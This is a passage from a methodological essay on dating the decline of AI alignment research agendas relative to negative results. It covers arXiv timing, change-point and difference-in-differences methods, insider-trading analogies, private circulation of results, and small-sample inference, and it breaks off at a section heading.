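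A researcher can measure how closely an agenda's papers follow conference deadlines by comparing each paper's first arXiv date with the submission deadline of the conference that later accepted it. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) assembled both dates for papers at 16 computer science conferences, so the comparison is practical for thousands of papers. Submissions also vary with the academic year. *Scienceography* (2012) found that computer science submissions to arXiv peaked in June and September, with a lull in between. A study should therefore compare each month with the same month in other years.

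The date should be the submission date of the paper's first version, rather than the year and month in its arXiv identifier. Those refer to the first announcement, which can fall in a later month, according to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*.

Changes in arXiv's rules can suddenly shift an agenda's paper count for reasons unrelated to the agenda. The Decoder reported that authors must now show proof of acceptance before posting review articles in computer science. An agenda that had attracted many surveys would have lost papers for that reason alone, so it is safest to exclude surveys from the count for all years. Contaldi notes that from 1 October 2026, each submitter may post only two new papers a month. This limit had not visibly reduced total submissions after three weeks, but it could delay papers from a small agenda if one busy person submits most of them.

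### A range of dates for the decline

Even a clean series does not reveal the month of a decline by eye. A change-point method tries every possible month as the date when the trend changed, and scores how well each fits. Contaldi's study is a good example. The model combined steady growth, a separate adjustment for each calendar month and another for the number of weekdays, with changes in growth at unknown dates. The score was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

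BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of estimated parameters. The second term penalises complexity because adding breaks always improves the fit. For each break, Contaldi reported the range of dates that scored within 2 points of the best one.

The estimated date of a change can depend on how many breaks the model allows. When Contaldi allowed one break after the pandemic, the range for its date was October 2022 to February 2023, which includes the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Contaldi allowed two, the second fell between December 2025 and February 2026, and the first moved back to the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. A study that allowed only one break could have credited ChatGPT with a change that may have begun months earlier. Contaldi concluded that this first break could not be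 separated from the recovery after the pandemic.

The ranges also vary greatly in width. For mathematics, the break fell in March or April 2026. For arXiv's artificial intelligence category, the best date was February 2024, but the range ran from September 2023 to January 2025, and adding the break hardly improved the score. The search always returns a best date, even when nothing happened. The artificial intelligence category receives thousands of papers a month, so an alignment agenda with ten or twenty will often have a range of many months, if there is good evidence of a break at all.

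A study of an agenda should apply this method to the agenda's activity relative to comparison agendas, so that growth in the whole field does not hide the decline. It must then combine the uncertainty about the break with the uncertainty about the lag. If the break in papers falls somewhere in months 4 to 8 and the typical lag is four to seven months, the change of direction happened between month −3 (4 − 7) and month 4 (8 − 4). If a negative result appeared in month 4, the decline probably came first, but the order is settled only if the whole range falls on one side of the result.

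## Results known privately before publication

A researcher might hear in March that a method has failed and drop the agenda in April, five months before the paper comes out in September. The researcher responded to evidence, but a study based on publication dates would count this as leaving without evidence. If enough people heard early, the whole decline could seem to come before the negative result.

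Researchers can learn of a negative result through drafts, talks and conversation before it is published. This private circulation can offset publication lag, which makes declines look later than they are. For example, if insiders learn of a failure six months early and immediately stop starting projects, but their papers take six months to appear, their output will drop in the month the negative result is published. An immediate fall in papers therefore suggests that researchers changed direction earlier, either because they knew of the result privately or for some unrelated reason.

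### Share prices before a takeover

A company that buys another usually pays more than the market price, so the target's shares jump when the plan becomes public. If word gets out early, the price starts to rise before the announcement. In *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, Keown and Pinkerton (1981) measured this early rise for 194 companies whose takeovers became public between 1975 and 1978. They wrote to each company to confirm the date of the first announcement, then collected daily share prices for about six months before it and six weeks after.

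For each share, they estimated how its daily return normally moved with the market:

expected return = α + β × return on the S&P 500 index

They fitted α and β on the first 100 trading days and left out the last 25 before the announcement, when news might already have leaked. Each day's abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected from α and β. Averaging over all the companies removes most of the noise in individual shares, and a running total shows how much of the rise came before the announcement.

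| Trading day | Average abnormal return | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 days before | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 day before | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Announcement | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 day after | 1.4% | 26.7% |

About half of the total rise came before the announcement, and the daily average was statistically significant on ten of the last eleven trading days before it.

Keown and Pinkerton put the start of the leak about a month before the announcement. One of their reasons is that the running total of abnormal returns turned positive 25 trading days before it. This is weak evidence, because their fitting method makes each share's abnormal returns sum to zero over the fitting period, so the total had to be zero when that period ended, at about the same point. Their better reason is that the average daily abnormal return was positive on 26 of the last 27 days. A study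 of an alignment agenda could make a similar mistake. The period that defines normal activity must end before anyone could have known about the failure, and ending it a little earlier should not change the apparent start of the leak.

At 76% of the companies, no registered insider (an officer, director or large shareholder who must report trades) bought or sold on the open market in the month before the announcement. Yet average trading volume in the week before the announcement was about three and a half times its level three months earlier. Keown and Pinkerton inferred that much of the trading went through third parties.

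Researchers who find a negative result may look active in an agenda for months after losing faith in the method, because they still have a paper to finish. Friends they told about the result are free to leave sooner. A study that checks only the paper's authors could therefore miss people who left because they heard the result before publication.

Early trading also has innocent explanations. In *Insiders, Outsiders, or Trend Chasers?*, Eyssell and Arshadi considered three sources of the rise in trading before takeover bids in the 1980s: registered insiders, informed outsiders who anticipated the bid, and investors who joined in because they saw prices and volumes rising. Researchers can leave an agenda before a negative result is public for similar reasons. One hears about a failed experiment, another works out from a close reading of the published papers that the method is in trouble, and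 a third sees respected colleagues leave, which is the only case of herding among the three.

Leaks vary in how often they happen and how long they last. *Informed Options Trading prior to M&A Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2015) found unusually high trading in share options before about a quarter of takeovers. *Take-over announcements and insider trading activity on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange* (Bhana, 1987) found that insiders seemed to take positions about 40 trading days before an announcement, somewhat earlier than in the American data. Alignment researchers therefore can't borrow a standard leak time from finance, and may not find one that suits all agendas.

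Keown and Pinkerton studied only completed takeovers, so their sample leaves out rumours of takeovers that never happened. A study that starts from published negative results likewise leaves out rumoured failures that nobody confirmed. An agenda's decline may also prompt someone to write up why it failed, in which case the early exits helped cause the publication.

### How much negative evidence stays private

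The best estimate of how often negative results go unpublished comes from psychology. In *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, Ingre and Nilsonne (2018) calculated that psychologists observe negative evidence 55 to 98 times for each negative result they publish. They based this on the observations that about 90% of published psychology studies report positive findings, and that only 36% of a sample of those findings replicated when a large collaboration repeated the studies.

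If between 5% and 20% of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, a replication rate this low implies that only 8% to 14% of the original tests came out positive. At 14%, it takes about 64 tests to get nine positive results, and the other 55 are negative. But the literature contains nine positive results for every negative one, so only one of those 55 is published.

The range depends on the assumed share of true hypotheses, which nobody can observe directly. It depends less on the replication rate. Raising that rate from 36% to 46% changes the range to 48 to 90 unpublished observations. But the estimate counts observations, and the number of people who know about them may be far smaller. For example, a psychologist who analyses one dataset in ten ways and reports only the one positive result has seen several negative results that colleagues may never hear about.

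Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for alignment. The nearest evidence from machine learning may be a review by McGreivy and Hakim, cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026), of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse.

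Unpublished failures do not always circulate. Nosek and Bar-Anan write that it is not uncommon for colleagues in a field to discover in conversation that they had all tried the same obvious approach and failed. Lee describes researchers learning months or years into a project that somebody elsewhere had quietly abandoned the same idea. Teams that fail separately in this way will probably leave an agenda at scattered dates, whereas if one result passes through a network, the people it reached should leave at around the same time.

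In prediction markets, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a replication of a published study succeeds, so the price works as a rough probability. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences and concluded that scientists have information about which findings will replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* gives the pooled accuracy as 73% for markets (76 of 104) and 66% for surveys (68 of 103). *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports accuracy of 61% to 86% in large forecasting projects. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes one project that repeated 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

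Lay people also seem to predict replications better than chance, though they have no access to laboratory gossip. Some of the forecasters' accuracy must therefore come from signs in the published papers, such as small samples or implausible claims, so these figures don't prove that researchers had heard about failed attempts. The forecasters may mostly resemble the informed outsiders in finance, who use public information to predict what is coming.

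### How private results travel in alignment

Shared drafts are probably the main written channel for unpublished results. In a LessWrong question, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, Wei Dai observed that drafts on AI safety often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of these comments left no trace in the final version. One participant in the discussion said that many drafts come out much later or never, and that they had joined a couple of important ones only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation. Even people active in the field can therefore differ greatly in what they have seen.

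In *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment work at the leading AI companies, Richard Ngo names several influential documents and talks that were not public. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote but never released a long document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, broadly that scaling up existing methods would go a long way towards general AI. In 2019 Jan Leike argued on similar grounds, in a talk to DeepMind's safety team, that general AI was about six years away. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind at the time, recalls that Shane Legg, one of its founders, was almost the only other person there who agreed.

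Researchers can take unpublished knowledge to a new employer, as Geoffrey Irving did when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to a book by Sebastian Mallaby, quoted by Ngo, Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased language models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but could not say so outright. Instead, he reproduced a paper written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", and urged colleagues to take language models more seriously. In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Someone reading only public papers would have missed part of the reason for this change of direction.

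These are arguments about where AI was heading, not negative results about alignment agendas, but they could still have drawn people away from agendas that such a future would make less relevant. A researcher who left agent foundations after reading Amodei's document would have been responding to an argument and would have had no failure to report. Anyone looking only for hidden negative results would misinterpret that departure.

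A footnote in Ngo's history mentions one private disappointment closer to the subject. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, knew of only two attempts there at more principled research on scalable oversight, and writes that neither "went very far". Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check. The footnote gives no dates, data or names. Colleagues presumably knew long before 2026 that these attempts had stalled, but nobody outside could have cited them as a reason for leaving.

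Overlapping authorship is easier to document. The SAE probing preprint and DeepMind's post shared two authors, so the 31 days between them don't measure how long the DeepMind team had to react. Some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have also kept most of their research private by policy.

Company rules can lengthen the delay. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month embargo on work the company considers strategic, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says staff could publish some papers only after a delay or not at all. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said DeepMind held back work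 that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

These accounts are second-hand, rely mostly on unnamed people, and concern commercially sensitive research more than alignment. DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing SAE results only days before the report, so the rules did not stop every negative finding. Still, a six-month embargo could explain why exits by company staff came six months before the public result.

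Outside evaluators, who test companies' models for dangerous behaviour, are becoming another group that knows results before publication. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text but did redact confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If an evaluator finds that a safety method fails and the company treats the details as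 confidential, a few dozen people might know months before the rest of the field.

### Replace the date with a window

The simplest remedy is to record both the earliest day anyone could plausibly have known about each negative result and the day it became public. Someone who left the agenda before the first date can't have been responding to that result, but someone who left between the two dates could have been, if they had access to it.

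The SAE probing project's negative conclusion is unusually easy to date. The project's interim post still recommended SAE probes, so unless the researchers misreported their opinion, they reached that conclusion in the 114 days between the post and the preprint.

Most projects do not publish the opposite conclusion first, so the researcher must reconstruct the opening date from other traces:

- **Repository histories** can date the experiment that failed, unless the team uploaded all its code at the end.
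- **Talk dates** show when an audience could have heard. Public seminars usually leave an announcement or slides. Closed talks may leave nothing, and Leike's is on record only because Ngo described it seven years later.
- **Submission deadlines** give a date by which a conference paper must have existed in some form. Its referees will have read it soon afterwards, but they are usually anonymous.
- **Acknowledgements** name people who probably saw a draft, but rarely say when. Some of them may have commented only on one paragraph.
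- **Edit histories** of shared documents can date each draft and comment, if the authors are willing to open them.

It also helps to ask the authors when they first believed the method had failed and whom they told. They should answer before seeing any data on exits, because people can easily misremember having known something all along.

These traces often show that people could have learned of a result at different times. Suppose a paper comes out on 1 September. The repository contains the failed experiment from 10 April, the authors gave a seminar on 20 May, and the people in the acknowledgements received a draft in early July. An author who left in late April could have been responding to the result, but a member of the seminar audience who left then could not. If they left in June, either could have been responding to it. For somebody with no known link to the project, the traces give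 no evidence of knowledge before publication.

### Compare people with and without access

A delay between finding a result and publishing it shows only that people could have known about it privately. To test whether private knowledge contributed to an agenda's decline, one can compare people who probably had early access to the result with people who probably did not. If it did contribute, those with access should leave the agenda first, and the others should follow after publication. If both groups leave early and at the same time, a common cause such as a funding cut or a new model is more likely.

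Suppose 40 insiders and 160 outsiders work on an agenda, and about 10% of each group normally leave in any six months. The table shows the share of each group's remaining members who leave in the six months before publication and in the six months after.

| Insiders before | Insiders after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% | Private circulation, then a public response |
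| 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | Everyone learned from the publication |
| 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | A common cause unrelated to the result |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Something affected only insiders |

With private circulation, 12 of the 40 insiders and 16 outsiders leave before publication. The total of 28 is only weak evidence of early exits, because 20 departures are normal and chance alone would often move that number by about four. The insiders' departures are clear evidence, because if the true rate were 10%, 12 or more of the 40 would leave less than once in a thousand tries. With only ten insiders, the same 30% would be three people, and at least three would leave by chance about 7% of the time. Many agendas are small enough for this to be a serious limitation.

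Comparing insiders with outsiders has an advantage over dating the whole decline. If both groups take equally long to publish, the lag delays both by the same amount, so the order in which they declined can be determined without knowing the lag. This fails if the insiders work at a company with an embargo. Their old projects would keep appearing for up to six extra months, which could hide a six-month head start. Stated exits or changes in the topics they post about would be safer evidence for this group.

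The effect of early access to a result is also hard to separate from the effect of status. People who read drafts tend to be well connected, so they also hear first about new grants, new models and what their prominent friends plan to do next. That news might lead them to leave an agenda early even if they don't know about the negative result. The best comparison is therefore between people who had access to the result and equally well-connected people who did not. For example, a study could match each acknowledged reader with someone of similar seniority and publication record who worked on the same agenda at another institution. If both left at the same time, the draft probably made little difference.

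Some outsiders who leave before publication will have judged the method from public papers, and the timing of their exits should be unrelated to when insiders leave. Others may have seen insiders leave and followed. If outsiders tend to leave a month or two after a close collaborator who had access to the result, the early decline could include both insiders who responded to the evidence and outsiders who copied them. But the collaborator may have told them the result, and only asking the people involved is likely to settle which happened.

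### Fix the limit in advance

Without a limit on how long before publication a result may have been known privately, no pattern of dates could count against the claim that agendas decline in response to evidence. Most negative evidence probably goes unpublished, and much discussion happens in documents that outsiders cannot see. A defender of the claim can therefore always suppose that insiders knew of a negative result, even if the agenda declined two years before the result was published or no result was ever published.

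A long window before publication also makes it likely that an insider will leave during it by chance, which can look like evidence that the result was known privately. Suppose an agenda has ten insiders and each has a 2% chance of leaving in any month for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one leaves is 45% within three months, 91% within 12 months and over 99.9% within three years. An early departure is therefore very weak evidence of private knowledge unless the window is short or the rate of exits is unusually high.

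A study should set a maximum length for the window of private knowledge before looking at who left and when. Nobody can learn from an experiment before starting the project, so the usual length of projects gives a reasonable limit. In the repository data from Brown and colleagues, nine tenths of preprint projects fell within 285 days. A study might therefore allow nine months for most results, and 15 months where it can document a six-month embargo. These limits are generous, since teams rarely know on the first day that a method has failed. Better evidence, such as the interim post on SAE probes, should only shorten the window.

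The study should also state in advance what would count against private circulation. For instance, it could require insiders to leave at a clearly higher rate than matched outsiders within the nine months, and apply the same test to agendas without a negative result to see how often it gives a false alarm. An agenda that declined a year before publication would then be recorded as having declined before the result was known, even if someone later says that everybody already knew about it. This will sometimes be wrong, because a few failures stay private for years. A researcher with a dated draft or email from that time can report it as a separate finding, without changing the rule for the other agendas.

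## Estimating the timing against comparison agendas

After estimating the earliest date at which people could have privately known about a negative result, and so responded to it, a researcher must still estimate how much work the agenda would have attracted without the result. Other agendas are the best guide, because they share the field's growth, its conference deadlines and many of its shocks. The general method, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that without the negative result, the agenda would have grown at the same rate as its comparisons.

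### A fall hidden by growth

An agenda produces 60 papers in the year before a negative result and 63 in the year after. Over the same two years, nine comparison agendas together go from 200 papers to 280.

agenda's growth = 63 ÷ 60 = 1.05

comparisons' growth = 280 ÷ 200 = 1.40

ratio = 1.05 ÷ 1.40 = 0.75

The agenda's output rose to 63 papers, but that is 21 fewer (25%) than the 84 the agenda would have produced if it had grown as fast as the comparison agendas.

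Measuring growth in papers instead of percentages gives a different answer. The average comparison agenda gained about nine papers, so one might have expected the affected agenda to grow from 60 to 69. Its actual count of 63 is only 9% below that. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026), a paper on categorical data, cites a general result by Roth and Sant'Anna that estimates can depend on this choice. Percentages are more natural for agendas of different sizes, since a group of five people wouldn't be expected to add as many papers as a group of fifty. But one new doctoral student can double the size of a very small agenda in a year, so the comparison agendas should be roughly similar in size and age.

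### The regression

A regression extends this calculation to many months and several affected agendas. With one affected agenda and two periods, it gives exactly the same ratio. The model for agenda a in calendar month t is:

expected papers(a, t) = exp(α_a + λ_t + Σ γ_j D_j(a, t))

- **α_a** is the agenda effect, which captures how large agenda a usually is.
- **λ_t** is the month effect, which captures whatever moves all the agendas together in month t, such as growth of the field or a conference deadline.
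- **D_j(a, t)** is 1 if month t falls j months after agenda a's negative result, and 0 otherwise. Months before the result have negative j. For comparison agendas, D is always 0.
- **γ_j** is the coefficient for event month j. It measures how far the affected agenda is above or below the level that the agenda and month effects predict.
- **Σ** adds the terms for every event month except the baseline, where γ is zero by definition.

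The exponential function, exp, turns the sum into a number of papers and makes the effects multiply. So exp(γ_j) is a ratio like the 0.75 above, and exp(γ_j) − 1 is the percentage change. In an example from *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022), the coefficient for a tariff cut's effect on bribes was −1.722, so the average bribe fell by 82%.

Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, can fit this model even when some months have no papers. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of the count can't handle those months, because zero has no logarithm. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) reports that of 48 articles that ran into this problem, 48% added a constant to every observation. Adding a constant distorts the estimated decline. If an agenda goes from two papers a month to one, the fall is 50%, but after adding one to each count it looks like 33% (from three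 to two). If the same papers are counted quarterly, the totals are six and three, and the fall looks like 43% (from seven to four).

The baseline must come before any plausible leak of the negative result. In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) write δ for the number of periods in which people might respond early, and use the last period before those as the baseline. If people might know the result privately for nine months before publication, the baseline is month −10. If an embargo extends that window to 15 months, it is month −16.

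A single month is a poor baseline for a small agenda. An agenda that averages five papers a month will often have three or seven by chance, and an unusual count in the baseline month shifts every coefficient up or down. Miller's *Online appendix for "An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models"* recommends setting the average coefficient over a longer reference period to zero instead, which also gives more precise estimates. Here that period could be the year from month −21 to month −10.

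Combining later months also helps. In Miller's simulated data, groups of two or three months seemed the best compromise, because longer ones blurred the shape of the effect. An agenda with five papers a month probably needs groups of six months or more, even at that cost. The results might then look like this invented example:

| Months from publication | γ | exp(γ) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
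| −33 to −22 | 0.02 | 1.02 | In step with the comparisons |
| −21 to −10 | 0 | 1.00 | Baseline |
| −9 to −1 | −0.05 | 0.95 | Little change while insiders might have known |
| 0 to 5 | −0.11 | 0.90 | Mostly projects begun before publication |
| 6 to 17 | −0.36 | 0.70 | Mostly projects begun after publication |

The last two interpretations assume a publication lag of about six months, which would mean the 10% shortfall just after publication reflects decisions made in the six months before.

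Plotting the agenda's actual papers beside the number the model predicts without the negative result also makes the estimate easier to check. A reader who sees 63 papers against a prediction of 84 can judge whether 84 was plausible, which is much harder to do from the equivalent coefficient of −0.29.

### Negative results at different dates

Studying several affected agendas together averages out some of the chance events particular to each. But their negative results will normally have different dates, and the standard regression can then give badly wrong estimates, because it also uses agendas as comparisons after their own negative results have appeared.

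For example, agenda A has a negative result in month 0 and declines slowly afterward, while agenda B has a negative result in month 12. Between months 6 and 18, A's output falls 40% and B's falls 20%. B therefore seems to have grown by a third relative to A (0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33), even though its negative result reduced work on it.

Callaway and Sant'Anna explain that such a regression averages the real effects with weights that can be negative, so the overall estimate can have the wrong sign even when every agenda responded in the same direction. They propose estimating the effect separately for each group of agendas with the same event date, comparing each group only with unaffected agendas, and then averaging the estimates.

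The comparisons can be agendas that never had a negative result or agendas that have not had one yet. Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest using the first group if it is large enough and similar to the affected agendas. In alignment it may not be similar, since some agendas have no negative results only because they are too new or too vague to test. Agendas still awaiting a negative result may be more similar, but they have to be dropped from the comparison before that result is published, because insiders might already be leaving. With a nine-month leak window, an agenda used as a comparison for month 12 must have no negative result up to month 21.

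Excluding the agendas that never had a negative result also makes the model harder to estimate. In one case in Miller's appendix, estimating the model with two units whose events are 12 periods apart requires 12 extra assumptions about the coefficients. Adding a third unit whose event comes one period after the earliest event reduces the number to one. Keeping at least a few never-affected agendas in the data avoids the problem.

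### Why a flat pre-trend proves little

If the coefficients for the months before the leak window are all close to zero, the agenda seems to have been growing in parallel with its comparisons. A noisy test can easily miss a pre-trend that matters, though researchers often treat the absence of a significant one as evidence that the comparison is sound.

Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could re-analyse 12 of them. For each, Roth calculated how steep a steady drift must be for the usual test to catch it half the time, and how much that drift would distort the estimated effect. In the worst case, the distortion was larger than the paper's original estimate, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule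 out.

Suppose there is one estimate before the event and one after it, both equally noisy. A steady drift pushes them equally far from zero in opposite directions. If a test of the earlier estimate detects the drift half the time, the later estimate will also look significant half the time, even when the event had no effect, which is ten times the intended false positive rate of 5%.

The bias can be worse in datasets that pass the test, because the estimates for the months before and after the negative result share a baseline. Consider an agenda that was already shrinking before its negative result. If its baseline month happens to be unusually high, the earlier months will look no higher, which hides the decline, and the later months will look especially low. In Roth's simulations, the bias for the first period after the event could be twice as large among datasets that passed the test.

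The test is nearly useless for alignment agendas because they publish so few papers. Suppose the agenda with 60 papers a year had been losing 10% relative to its comparisons every half-year, for reasons unrelated to the negative result. Comparing the two halves of the earlier year would show a significant difference only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no drift. But the same drift, continuing into the next year, would produce a ratio of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), accounting for most of the observed drop to 0.75.

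If the baseline year ended in month −10 instead of month −1, the same drift would build up for nine more months, and the ratio would be about 0.69 even if the negative result had no effect. Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that allowing for an earlier response requires the agendas to stay parallel for longer.

One remedy is to estimate the agenda's own trend and remove it. Miller warns against fitting that trend to the whole period, because a gradual response looks like a trend, and the model will remove part of the response. Fitting the trend only to months before anyone could have known about the negative result is safer. In the example, that leaves a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.81 = 0.93, a fall of 7% instead of 25%. But the trend estimate is very uncertain, so the 7% is too.

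Another approach, developed by Rambachan and Roth among others, is to ask how much the drift would have to change to overturn the conclusion. If the drift steepened from 10% to about 13% per half-year, it would account for the whole relative fall. If that change is plausible, the comparison does not show that the negative result reduced work on the agenda.

A visible pre-trend is also ambiguous. It could mean that insiders left early because they knew about the failure, or that the agenda was fading anyway. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula that includes both:

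true effect = measured change + early effect − drift

The measured change is how much the agenda changed from the last period before publication to the first period after it, relative to the comparison agendas. The early effect is how much insiders had already changed the agenda by the last period before publication. The drift is how much the agenda would have changed between the two periods without the negative result.

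Suppose a large agenda loses 5 papers relative to its comparison agendas in the half-year before a negative result is published and another 20 in the half-year after. If the early loss came entirely from the result leaking, the true effect is a loss of 25 papers. If it came from a drift that continued at the same pace, 5 of the later losses would have happened anyway, and the true effect is a loss of 15. The paper counts are the same in both cases, so refining the regression can't distinguish them, but comparing insiders with equally well-connected outsiders might.

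Fenaroli addresses this by calculating which combinations of early response and drift would overturn a conclusion. One application is to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug programme for older people, which the government announced about two years before it began. Some people may have put off buying drugs until the programme started. Fenaroli found that allowing for this made the estimated rise in drug spending easier to overturn, but the rise still held as long as later drift was no larger than the largest earlier drift. A study of an agenda could present its result in the same way.

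### How much one agenda can show

Even if parallel trends holds exactly, the ratio of 0.75 in the first example is uncertain because the counts are small. For independent papers, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

√(1/60 + 1/63 + 1/200 + 1/280) = 0.203

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to a ratio gives a 95% range of roughly 0.50 to 1.12, so the negative result might have halved the agenda's output, or the agenda might have done slightly better than the comparison agendas.

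Papers are not independent, because one team may publish several at once. If the variance of the counts is twice what independence implies, the range widens to 0.43 to 1.32. Even if papers were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a true 25% fall would require about four times as many papers in every count, or 240 a year for the affected agenda before its negative result. Few alignment agendas are that large. Pooling four agendas of 60 papers, each with the same relative fall, narrows the range to 0.58 to 0.97 even with the original comparisons, but only if the four cases are independent.

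Standard statistical software often gives much more confident answers. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison between one affected unit and 100 unaffected ones, with no true effect. A test with the usual robust standard errors found a significant difference 84% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. With five affected units, the rate was still 15%.

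The test fails because the regression has a separate term for the effect and can fit the one affected unit exactly. That unit's error then appears to be zero, so the software cannot estimate how much the unit varies by chance. In the simulation, the true variance was about 99 times the average estimate. Adding more comparison units does not help. Standard errors clustered by unit, which many economists would use by default in an event study, have the same problem. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting them when only one unit is affected.

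They describe two ways to get the missing information. One is to assume that the affected unit varies about as much as the comparisons do, which works best with many similar comparisons. The other is to use the affected unit's own history, which requires many periods and reasonably stable behaviour. Both are hard to use in alignment studies, because there are few comparable agendas and an agenda's growth in 2023 may be a poor guide to its normal variation in 2025.

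The simplest version of the first approach is a placebo ranking. The researcher pretends that each comparison agenda in turn had the negative result, calculates its ratio against the other comparisons, and sees where the real ratio falls in the list. Suppose one of the nine comparisons went from 30 papers to 24, another stayed at 22, and the rest grew enough to bring the total to 280. Those two have ratios of 0.53 and 0.69, so the affected agenda's 0.75 is only the third lowest of ten, even though neither of those two had a negative result. If every agenda were equally likely to hold each place, an agenda picked beforehand would be in the bottom three 30% of the time, so the p-value is 0.30.

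The p-value could never have been below 0.10, even if the affected agenda had stopped completely. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) gives the rule that with N placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (N + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 comparison agendas. Adding less similar agendas to reach that number would weaken the assumption that the negative result could equally well have affected any of them.

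The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as the number of affected agendas grows. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) describes a test that assigns the event to every possible combination of groups. Two affected agendas and nine comparisons can form 55 different pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.018. The San Juan study also uses placebos in time, which assign the event to false earlier dates. These would be less useful for agendas than their number suggests, because false events in March and April would share most of the same papers.

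Small agendas are also more likely to rank at the extremes because their ratios are noisier. Dividing the logarithm of each ratio by its standard error reduces this problem. With so few agendas, the range and the full list of placebo ratios will usually be more informative than the p-value.

### Comparisons that absorb the people who left

Researchers who leave an agenda usually join another one. If they join a comparison agenda, its output rises as the affected agenda's output falls, so the study counts the same move twice.

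In the first example, suppose that everyone who left moved to one of the comparison agendas and kept publishing at the same rate. All ten agendas together grew 32%, from 260 papers to 343. If nobody had moved, the affected agenda would have had about 79 papers, so the true fall is 20%, not 25%. The error is modest because the comparison agendas are large. With a single comparison agenda that grew from 20 papers to 28, the same calculation gives a true fall of only 8%.

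Researchers who leave a declining agenda may move to one in the comparison group and raise its paper count. To check for this, one can look up where they went and either drop those agendas from the comparison group or subtract the papers they wrote there. Dropping agendas may remove the most similar comparisons. Other interpretability methods, for example, share conferences, skills and employers with SAEs, but disappointed SAE researchers are also most likely to move to them. More distant agendas avoid this problem but share fewer of the same shocks.

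Negative results can also damage neighbouring agendas. If negative results on SAEs made people doubt interpretability in general, other interpretability methods would decline too, and comparing SAEs with them would understate the effect. Near and distant comparison groups are therefore worth reporting separately. If the estimated fall is much larger against the near group than against the distant one, the near agendas probably absorbed researchers from the declining one, whereas a smaller fall suggests that the doubts spread.

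### Other events in the same months

Month effects control for anything that changes all agendas in the same proportion, but not for events that affect agendas differently, such as a funder withdrawing from one agenda, a new model making one method obsolete, or a senior researcher changing jobs. Any of these could coincide with a negative result.

Dropping one team at a time shows whether the decline depends on a single group. Suppose one company's team wrote 15 of the agenda's 60 papers before the negative result and 3 of its 63 papers afterwards. Everyone else went from 45 papers to 60, which is 33% growth against 40% for the comparisons, so the ratio without the team is 0.95. Nearly all the relative fall comes from that team's exit. The team may have left because of the negative result or because it lost its budget, but in either case other groups kept publishing on the agenda.

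To test whether funding caused a decline, the most useful comparison is with people who had the same funder but worked on other agendas. If their output fell equally, funding is a likelier explanation than the negative result. To test whether a new model caused it, the researcher can look at other agendas that relied on the same older models. These checks only work for causes somebody has thought of, so it helps to list the grants, model releases and departures around the time of the negative result before estimating anything.

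Financial event studies get much of their precision from a narrow window around the event, which is less likely to include other events that could affect the result. This works because stock prices respond within minutes. Researchers take months to publish, so a window long enough to capture their response will nearly always include another event important to the field.

### When the decline produces the negative result

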